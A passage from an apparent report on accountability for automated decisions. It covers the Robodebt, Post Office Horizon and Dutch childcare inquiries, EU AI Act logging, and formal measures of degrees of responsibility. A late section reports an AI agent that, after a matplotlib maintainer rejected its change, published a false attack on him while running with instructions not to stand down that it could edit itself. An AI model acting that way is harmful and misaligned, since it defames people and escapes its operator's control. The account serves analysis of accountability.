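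In February and March 2026, Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on executive pay, asked who is accountable for a company's AI strategy. Fortune (2026) reported that 32 per cent of top executives said they were accountable as a group, 27 per cent named individual business leaders, 22 per cent the level below the top executives, and 17 per cent the heads of functions such as finance and legal. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) describes a later Pearl Meyer survey in which only 34 per cent of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI. Among board members, who are further from those decisions, 53 per cent thought it was clear.

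## What public inquiries found about three failed automated systems

Unlike real organisations, the participants in these experiments had no files to withhold or lawyers to consult. The best evidence of how organisations behave once people complain about a system is in their internal emails and legal advice, which outsiders rarely see. Official inquiries obtained such papers after three scandals, which concerned Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software; and the Dutch tax authority's pursuit of parents who claimed childcare benefit. Only the Dutch authority used a system that learned from data. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches.

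### How Robodebt worked

In Australia, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services invited her to show that she had reported correctly. If she didn't, it demanded money back.

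Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in 13 fortnights of a year and claims benefit for the other 13, when she has no work. She truthfully reports earning nothing in those fortnights. The software assigns $1,000 to each of them, so she appears to have hidden $13,000.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports a minister's estimate that it unlawfully raised about $1.2 billion, apparently in US dollars, from 433,000 people. SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* describes the case of Nicole Hibberd-Smith, who had gone on to benefits after her husband died unexpectedly and then received a letter saying she owed 3,000 Australian dollars. She gave up on getting legal help because the waiting list was so long, and borrowed money to pay.

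### What officials did with the legal advice

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and wanted the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

On 27 February 2015, while the departments were preparing a proposal for cabinet's budget committee, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials more than once that the scheme would not use averaging. He also deleted the references to averaging from the proposal and added a statement that the method of assessing income would not change. The committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell knew averaging would be central to the scheme and had deliberately misled the officials. His lawyers argued that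 he had followed instructions from his superior, Malisa Golightly, who had died before the inquiries began. The commission thought he had probably devised the false statements himself, and that even an order to deceive would not have excused him.

By the time the committee approved the scheme, the two officials knew that it involved averaging and had come to accept that it was lawful. An argument about the phrase "as a last resort" persuaded them. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had sometimes averaged a person's income as a last resort, after looking for better information from other sources. Robodebt averaged it whenever a person failed to respond, without anyone looking for better information. Human Services called this a last resort too, and the commission accepted that some of the department's staff honestly saw no difference in principle.

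By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, began an inquiry. In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, left the 2014 advice out of the reply. When the office asked again, she approved a reply that made three false claims:

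- Human Services had changed the scheme in response to her department's concerns.
- Her department had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed a change in the law.
- The 2014 advice was about a different plan.

The official who prepared this reply may have believed it, but the commission found that Wilson knew it was misleading. The commission thought she feared severe criticism for letting her department accept the scheme without proper legal advice. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of the averaging did not comply, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

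Ministers defended the scheme in public. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* summarises the 2023 findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses. Stuart Robert had cited statistics on the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right, and Alan Tudge had known by January 2017 that the scheme was sending out inaccurate notices. Christian Porter had misled the public about whether the scheme was fair and lawful. The Royal Commission thought the scheme would probably have ended in early 2017 if he had promptly asked his department for advice then. Porter said he had acted in good faith on the advice he received, Tudge rejected the criticism of his conduct, and Robert said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

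### Two inquiries, two sets of findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a chapter that remained sealed until March 2026 (Canberra Daily, *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*). The two commissions often disagreed.

| Person | What the Royal Commission found | What the anti-corruption commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Did nothing to make sure that cabinet knew about the averaging | Corrupt: he misled Social Services, though perhaps not cabinet |
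| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt, for the same reason |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly kept quiet about the law in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading cabinet's committee, and acted to keep the scheme's illegality from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
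| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed the proposal to mislead cabinet | Not corrupt |

Morrison, who later became prime minister, had signed a briefing in February 2015 that the Royal Commission took to mean that averaging would need a change in the law. The final proposal did not mention averaging. The anti-corruption commission accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency. It noted that the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, that the head of his department had certified it, and that ministers in budget meetings worked mostly from summaries. It also reasoned that the finance department must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, but nobody there had objected. Morrison (2026), *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, treats the report as clearing him.

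The anti-corruption commission was asking whether Morrison had been dishonest, but he may have had to answer for the scheme even if he hadn't been. The commission accepted that ministers are ultimately responsible for proposals they take to cabinet, even without any personal failing. This is what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, and its weakness, as Bovens described, is that the minister can truthfully reply that he relied on his department.

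The Royal Commission also found that Campbell had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a written report that her department had paid for. The anti-corruption commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, and none of the eight documents it received contained one. Campbell could still have given the instruction orally. Golightly's supposed assurance to Wilson that the scheme would not use averaging was also oral and undocumented.

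Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. The commission decided the facts on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Australian law also bars prosecutors from using their testimony to the commission against them, including Withnell's admission that he had always known the plan involved averaging. The commission thought the evidence would leave a reasonable doubt without such admissions.

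The commission at first declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, The Canberra Times reported in June 2024 in *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The commission's inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission appointed a former judge to reconsider the decision. The prediction about new evidence was wrong, since both findings of corruption relied partly on new admissions.

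By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations, and was still investigating seven others. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money it had taken, and settled a class action for A$112 million. Hibberd-Smith was among those who got no compensation. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, saw no practical way to set up a compensation scheme.

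### Horizon and its supplier

The Post Office used Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, to record transactions in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated them as thieves and brought many of the prosecutions itself. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted, courts convicted all but 50 to 60 of them, and some 236 went to prison. In July 2025 the public inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, which linked the scandal to 13 suicides.

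Many subpostmasters have testified that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having such problems. Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had "bugs, errors and defects", and that Post Office officials should have known. Both groups nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the system's data was accurate. On these findings, ignorance would be a poor excuse for the Post Office. It depended on Fujitsu for technical knowledge, but as a direct customer it could have asked. The subpostmasters had no contract with Fujitsu and could not see its records of errors.

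In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had not disclosed bugs he knew about. Those convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu's role therefore went beyond selling faulty software, because it held the evidence that could have cleared the subpostmasters and its employee told courts that the software was reliable.

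The Post Office also limited what individual victims could say. Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster falsely accused of stealing £100,000, killed himself in 2013. According to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, the inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The first published volume of Williams's inquiry dealt with the suffering and the compensation and left his conclusions on fault for later, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. That order made sense for victims who were still waiting for money. Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and knew of no conspiracy. She lost her CBE, a British honour, in February 2024.

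Criminal cases will take longer. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, police in 2026 had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and held eight million documents. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but said they might miss that date by up to five years unless they nearly doubled their team of 111 investigators. Their projected budget was up to £19.3 million for the 2026–27 financial year and beyond. The Post Office paid one law firm £86 million between 2000 and 2024.

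The compensation schemes had awarded more than £1 billion by June 2025, and the government had set aside £2 billion. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office more than its lawyers. Other public bodies had also relied on the Post Office. The government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department had still not finished reviewing those cases in July 2026.

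### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare. If it suspected fraud or found a mistake in the paperwork, it often demanded a whole year's allowance back. To choose which applications its staff should check, it used a model trained on earlier applications to give each new one a risk score. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory.

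The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Officials used it to help choose whom to investigate, but rules and officials' decisions determined how much parents had to repay. Many parents also came under suspicion for other reasons, for example because the authority was investigating the agency that arranged their childcare.

Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath reported that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month. In 2026 Palmen was the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

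About 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each victim gets at least €30,000. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) gives an average of over €40,000, which would make a total of at least €1.7 billion. About 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses such as a home or a job, and about 3,300 of them had received compensation. About 9,000 others were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them, so the government asked them to choose a quicker route. One such route was handling about 300 applications a month in September 2026, and Palmen said it needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van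 Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)).

The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, citing internal emails and memos and seven people closely involved in the assessments. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims. If NRC is right, at most about 23,000 of the parents recognised were real victims, and the department repeated one of the faults of the first scandal while trying to repair it.

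The courts are still deciding who else can claim. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the three children of one mother. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, some of it rightly, and had seized part of her wages. The state had paid her €197,092 in compensation and the children €22,000 between them. The court held that the state could have foreseen the effect on the whole family and had taken too little account of the children. It called the case exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in parliament on 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

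### Complexity or choice

Little of the difficulty in understanding Robodebt was technical. Anyone who knew that the software divided a year's pay by 26 could see that it would get the fortnightly income of people with irregular work wrong. Its lawfulness was a harder question, but Social Services had obtained advice on that before the scheme began. The anti-corruption commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from Golightly, and his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law. A department can correct such failures to find out by asking its lawyers, but Withnell's assurances and Wilson's replies were deliberate.

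Horizon was technically harder to understand. A subpostmaster could not tell whether a shortfall came from a bug, a mistake at the till or a dishonest assistant, and even an expert would have needed Fujitsu's records to find out. Fujitsu had those records, so the subpostmasters' difficulty was mostly due to secrecy. The Dutch scores were probably the hardest to understand, because a model that learns from data may not provide a reason that an official could give a parent. But nobody needed to understand the model to read Palmen's memo, or to see that demanding a whole year's allowance over a small mistake was harsh.

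In all three cases, people's choices explain most of the concealment. Two of those choices fit agency laundering. The Post Office claimed its software was more reliable than it was, and Robert did much the same when he vouched for the accuracy of the debts. The other choices had less to do with the technology. Wilson would have misled the Ombudsman in the same way if clerks had done the averaging by hand.

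However, the evidence may exaggerate this. Governments set up inquiries when they already suspect serious wrongdoing, and lawyers and judges reading emails are better at finding a misleading letter than an obscure software fault. Inquiries also can't show how often organisations honestly fix faulty systems, because those cases seldom cause a scandal.

### What an inquiry can do that a complainant cannot

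Hibberd-Smith had one letter and no way to see the government's legal advice. The Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Post Office inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined about 2.3 million pages. Inquiries on this scale could compare what an organisation told one audience with what its staff told one another. They could also compare thousands of cases, while a subpostmaster calling the helpline knew only her own.

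The power to compel evidence mattered a great deal. The Ombudsman asked for the right document in February 2017 and relied on the department to supply it. In Britain, the government first set up a review of Horizon without the powers of a statutory inquiry. Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, refused to take part because he thought it would let the government brush the matter under the carpet. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* credits his refusal with helping to turn it into a statutory inquiry. (Claimants in civil courts can also obtain documents under disclosure rules, which the section on compensation claims covers.)

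But inquiries assign responsibility slowly, and they cannot punish anyone. The Royal Commission reported more than three years after Robodebt ended, and the anti-corruption commission almost three years after that. By then Golightly was dead, and Withnell and Wilson had retired from the public service, so the government could no longer dismiss or demote them. Inquiries can recommend changes but cannot require them. The British government tracks what has happened to the Horizon recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated in October 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026)).

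The anti-corruption commission heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days, partly because public hearings might have prejudiced a prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* disputes this reason, noting that courts still convicted several politicians whom the equivalent body in New South Wales had questioned in public. The criticism has some force, because the victims can read which witnesses the commission believed but never saw them answer questions.

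### What the cases show about machine learning

These scandals show that an organisation can hide its responsibility behind software even when the software is not intelligent. They are much weaker evidence about Matthias's responsibility gap, which requires a machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Robodebt did what its designers had planned. Horizon behaved in ways its designers had not intended, but Fujitsu's staff knew about it. Only the Dutch model learned, and the Dutch inquiries mostly concern what officials did to parents after choosing whom to investigate.

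A trained model would probably have been harder to investigate. A Robodebt recipient who still had her payslips could prove that a debt was wrong, and a lawyer could compare the averaging rule with the statute. The invented insurer's tool has no written rule for refusing a particular patient, only a score, and its supplier could call a wrongful refusal one of the expected errors. An inquiry could still obtain the emails between the claims director and the supplier about the cut-off and the error rate. Investigators would also need the version of the model running that day to find out why the tool had marked that patient's claim, and the supplier might have replaced it several times before an inquiry began.

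## Tracing and measuring each party's contribution

An investigator could find out far more about the decision to refuse the patient if the insurer and its supplier had kept good records at the time. Records can show who did what, but not how much each party contributed to the result. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate those contributions.

### What to record

To make the refusal traceable, somebody would need to keep at least the following:

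| What to record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The version of the tool, and of the language model inside it, that ran that day | Whether a test carried out today examines the same system |
| The claim as the tool received it | Whether the hospital letter was missing |
| The score, the cut-off, and who set the cut-off and when | Whether a slightly different cut-off would have paid the claim, and whom to ask about it |
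| What the doctor's screen showed, how long she had it open, and what she did | Whether she had a chance to notice the mistake |
| What each system sent to the next | Where a piece of information went missing |

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives a similar but more detailed list for systems that detect financial fraud. He separates evidence that a company followed its procedure from evidence for judging whether the procedure was good. In his example, a payment scores 0.72 and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75, but it later proves fraudulent. A log that records only "passed" shows that the system worked as designed. An investigator also needs the score, the threshold, and the reasons for choosing 0.75 for this type of payment.

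The company has to record what the model received and did while it was running. Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is a poor substitute, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation that may misrepresent what led to its answer, as a commentary in Observer points out.

Solozobov admits that a record of an approval cannot show whether the review was real or ceremonial. The time spent helps identify sham reviews in extreme cases, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the average review time at Cigna. But a doctor who knows that her employer times her could keep each file open for a plausible 12 minutes without reading it.

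*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) shows the same limit in academic peer review. ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken its ban on language models, and it rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Detecting a model's involvement is weak evidence of whether the reviewer understood the criticisms and could defend them. Ye proposes that institutions instead identify the judgments that matter most and require a person to explain, endorse and, if necessary, correct each one. Ye warns that people who expect to lose credit for using AI will switch to private tools that leave no trace, so heavier logging can produce worse records.

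### The logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

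No such list exists for recruitment or credit scoring. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that the necessary data depend on the system's purpose and on a risk assessment. It suggests giving every dataset and training run its own identifier.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. In the scandals described above, evidence took much longer than six months to come out. The Dutch parliament saw Palmen's memo three years after she wrote it, and convicted subpostmasters waited seven years to learn of the legal advice that would have helped them. A regulator could argue that a decision about someone's livelihood calls for a longer period, but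 the Act does not name one. None of the three articles lets the person affected see the logs.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects more broadly that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It says such logs usually include inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, and argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper seems right about the failures, but its reading of the law is less certain. Article 12 requires traceability of the system's "functioning", and explicitly requires the names of the people who checked a result only for biometric identification.

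The logging duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

### When every log is accurate

Suppose the insurer's document system logs that it sent the patient's complete file, including the hospital letter, at 9.02. The supplier's tool logs that it received a file without the letter at 9.02 and scored it correctly. Each company can use its own log to show that its system worked. The letter was a scanned image, and it disappeared when the file changed format between the two systems, a step that neither company recorded.

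The commentary in Observer describes a longer chain, which it considers a few years away. One agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent checks it, and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. The patient blames whichever company she can see. The commentary proposes a shared standard for what each system must record at a handover. It expects incentives to be a bigger obstacle than engineering, because a record that traces the handover also shows who made the mistake. It says aviation got its maintenance records because insurers and buyers required them.

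The insurer and its supplier could solve their version of the problem quite cheaply. Both could log the handover under the same reference number, along with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents and that changes if the contents change. If the two hashes differ, the file changed on the way. Neither company would have to keep an extra copy of the patient's medical records to prove it. The hashes would not show what had changed, and they would not help if the letter had gone missing before the insurer sent the file.

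### Degrees of responsibility

Once the records show what everyone did, one can ask how much each act mattered. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a simple measure. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's act alone. If the act played no part in causing the outcome, the degree is 0.

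If a motion passes by 11 to 0, one voter's choice would decide the result only if five of the others had voted against it, making it 6 to 5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the motion passes by 6 to 5, any member of the majority could have stopped it, so *k* is 0 and each of those six has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, and in this second case they add up to 6.

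The insurer refused the patient's claim because the supplier's tool gave it a certain score, the claims director had set a certain cut-off, and the doctor approved the refusal. Without any one of these, the insurer would have paid. Each was decisive without any other change, so the supplier, the director and the doctor each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives a different answer because it divides up a fixed total. To calculate it, one imagines the parties joining in one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each makes on joining. For *n* parties, party *i*'s share is

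Σ |*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*J* with *i*) − *v*(*J*)]

where *J* runs over every group that leaves out *i*, |*J*| is the size of the group, and *v* is the value of what a group brings about, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for a payment. The three parties can join in six orders. The refusal happens only when the last one joins, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

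The two measures come apart further when more people take part:

| Arrangement | Degree of responsibility, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|
| Score, cut-off and approval are all necessary | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two further approvals are also necessary | 1 | 1/5 |
| Three doctors approve, but one approval would be enough (counting only the doctors) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Shapley shares suit questions like how to split a bill, because they must add up to the whole. They are misleading about whether somebody has to answer for a decision. The claims director's act was just as decisive even though a supplier and a doctor also had to act, and his degree of responsibility stays at 1 however many necessary steps the insurer adds. Dividing up a decision therefore need not reduce anybody's responsibility for it.

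However, an organisation can lower a person's degree of responsibility by making that person dispensable. When three doctors sign where one signature would do, each can truthfully say that her signature made no difference. Thompson rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, and a low degree of responsibility does not answer his objection.

We can't tell from either measure who deserves blame, because both treat the director, who had plenty of time to choose the cut-off, the same as the doctor, who had 72 seconds. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility she should have expected to have, given what she believed at the time. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have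 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame takes account of what people knew, but not of what they would have lost by refusing.

The results also depend on whom the investigator counts. If the language model inside the tool was necessary for the score, its developer should be counted too. The other three parties' Shapley values then fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although their conduct has not changed.

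### When chance plays a part

People can rarely be sure what would have happened if one party had acted differently. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the Shapley value to such cases. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20 per cent of the time and the second car 60 per cent of the time.

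| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash if any other car brakes |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither of them | 0.12 |

The first car's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2), or 0.64. The second car's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6), or 0.24. The first car's share is larger because its brakes were better, so failing to use them made more difference. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked. It is sensible to assign that part to neither car, since nobody could have avoided that harm.

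The same method gives the claims director and the doctor different shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper cut-off would have wrongly marked the patient's claim 10 per cent of the time, and that the doctor, trying her best in 72 seconds, would have missed the mistake 70 per cent of the time. In fact he kept the bad cut-off and she approved without reading. His share is then about 0.77 and hers about 0.17. These shares are much closer to how most people would judge the two than 1/3 each, because the calculation includes what each could have prevented.

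Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, on which there is no consensus. The practical difficulty is finding the probabilities. The insurer could estimate the doctor's by planting known mistakes in her queue, but an outsider would have to trust the insurer's result.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Companies now also divide tasks among several AI agents, one of which may plan the work while others search, write code or check results. If the task fails, somebody has to read a long transcript to find out where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do this automatically. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the decisive error in each log, the earliest step at which a correction would have turned failure into success. The best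 method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Those figures come from models of 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. An accuracy of 53.5 per cent can help an engineer decide where to look first, but would be a poor basis for holding anyone liable. The definition of a decisive error also picks out one agent even when several agents' mistakes were each necessary for the failure, so the others may also have a degree of responsibility of 1. An investigation must also identify who gave the agent its instructions and access.

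Records are also harder to keep for AI agents. Solozobov assessed, without testing any real system, whether four types of system would produce the six kinds of evidence he asks for. By his analysis, a system of fixed rules inherently produces five and an agentic system inherently produces none, because an agentic system spreads a decision over many steps, some of them inside other companies' services. Even good evidence of this kind is not enough. In the Robodebt case, anybody could reconstruct the arithmetic, but officials still misled the Ombudsman about the law.

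Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for courts. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

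- its pursuit of goals, as a stand-in for intent
- its ability to predict consequences, as a stand-in for foresight
- its safeguards, as a stand-in for the care those people took

The court would then put the developers, deployers, users and agents on a graph showing who influenced whom, and use it to apportion culpability, though the system itself would never be a defendant.

Safeguards are good evidence, because somebody decided whether to include them. The goals are weaker evidence of what the user intended, because in the example the agents persisted with a step he had not asked for and may not have imagined. Mukherjee and Chang work through five kinds of case, from a car collision to a price-fixing cartel. Using the graph also requires records that companies often do not keep, and the court must already know who the user was.

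### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents, and nobody knew who was operating it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a person's involvement in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

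The attack ran to about 1,100 words and contained false claims. Days later the agent was still active, and nobody had come forward. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to its blog without reading his account.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports what the agent's operator eventually said in an anonymous statement. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He gave it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. When it told him about comments on its work, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. A file of plain-English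 instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of those lines were added.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He bases this partly on a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and on how quickly the long posts appeared. But the operator's statement cannot be verified and the agent's logs are not public, so the estimate is based on what anyone could see on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

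Nguyen and colleagues say that nobody could identify the operator for over a week, while Shambaugh says that he came forward after six days. He did not give his name when he came forward, so he still could not be identified. He made his apology conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and he never explained why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

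The operator may not have foreseen this particular post, but he set up an agent that could publish unread text about real people, told it not to consult him, and could have switched it off at any time. If he had acted differently on any of these points, the attack might never have appeared or would have come down sooner. However, Shambaugh had no way to find him.

### Tying agents to their owners

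Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier linked to information about it. One reason is that, after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut a system down.

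Such an identifier doesn't have to reveal the owner's name to everyone. With a car number plate, for example, a passer-by can note the number and the authorities can look up the owner. GitHub could require anyone who registers an account for an agent to verify their contact details, and could disclose those details only after a serious complaint or a court order. Shambaugh could then have reported the account and reached the operator within a day or two.

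The scheme works best for agents that a company runs as a service, because the company can attach the identifier and already knows its customers. OpenClaw's operator ran the software himself, so no company was in a position to attach one. For agents like his, a code-sharing website, an email provider or a bank would have to do the check. Those firms would also need to know which accounts belong to agents, and an operator who wants to do harm will register his agent as a person. A website could respond by checking every user's identity, but that would take away the anonymity of people who have good reasons for it, such as whistle-blowers.

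I think the case for identifiers is strongest where agents can spend money, sign contracts or contact large numbers of strangers, and where people already expect to identify themselves.

An identifier's usefulness depends on whom it leads to. If the insurer used an agent to write to patients, an identifier that gave only the company's name would send a complainant back to the call centre. The commentary in Observer recommends that a company name one person for each system it deploys, and that this person have the authority to change the system or shut it down. At the insurer, that would have to be the claims director or somebody who can overrule him.

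## When companies and executives answer for what an AI system does

Suppose the insurer's refusal letters say a doctor has reviewed each claim, but its records show she never opened most of the files. A prosecutor who thinks this was fraud can charge the people who knew. Charging the insurer is harder, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind and a company can act and think only through people. Courts and legislatures have therefore developed rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and whose knowledge count as the company's. These rules differ a good deal between countries and were made with human employees in mind.

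### Whose mind counts as the company's

English courts long looked only at the people at the top when deciding whether a company was at fault. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971, a Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheap packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager hadn't noticed that the cheap packets had run out. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the mistake was the fault of "another person". The Lords decided that the manager counted as another person, because only those in overall control, such as the directors, were the company's "directing mind and will".

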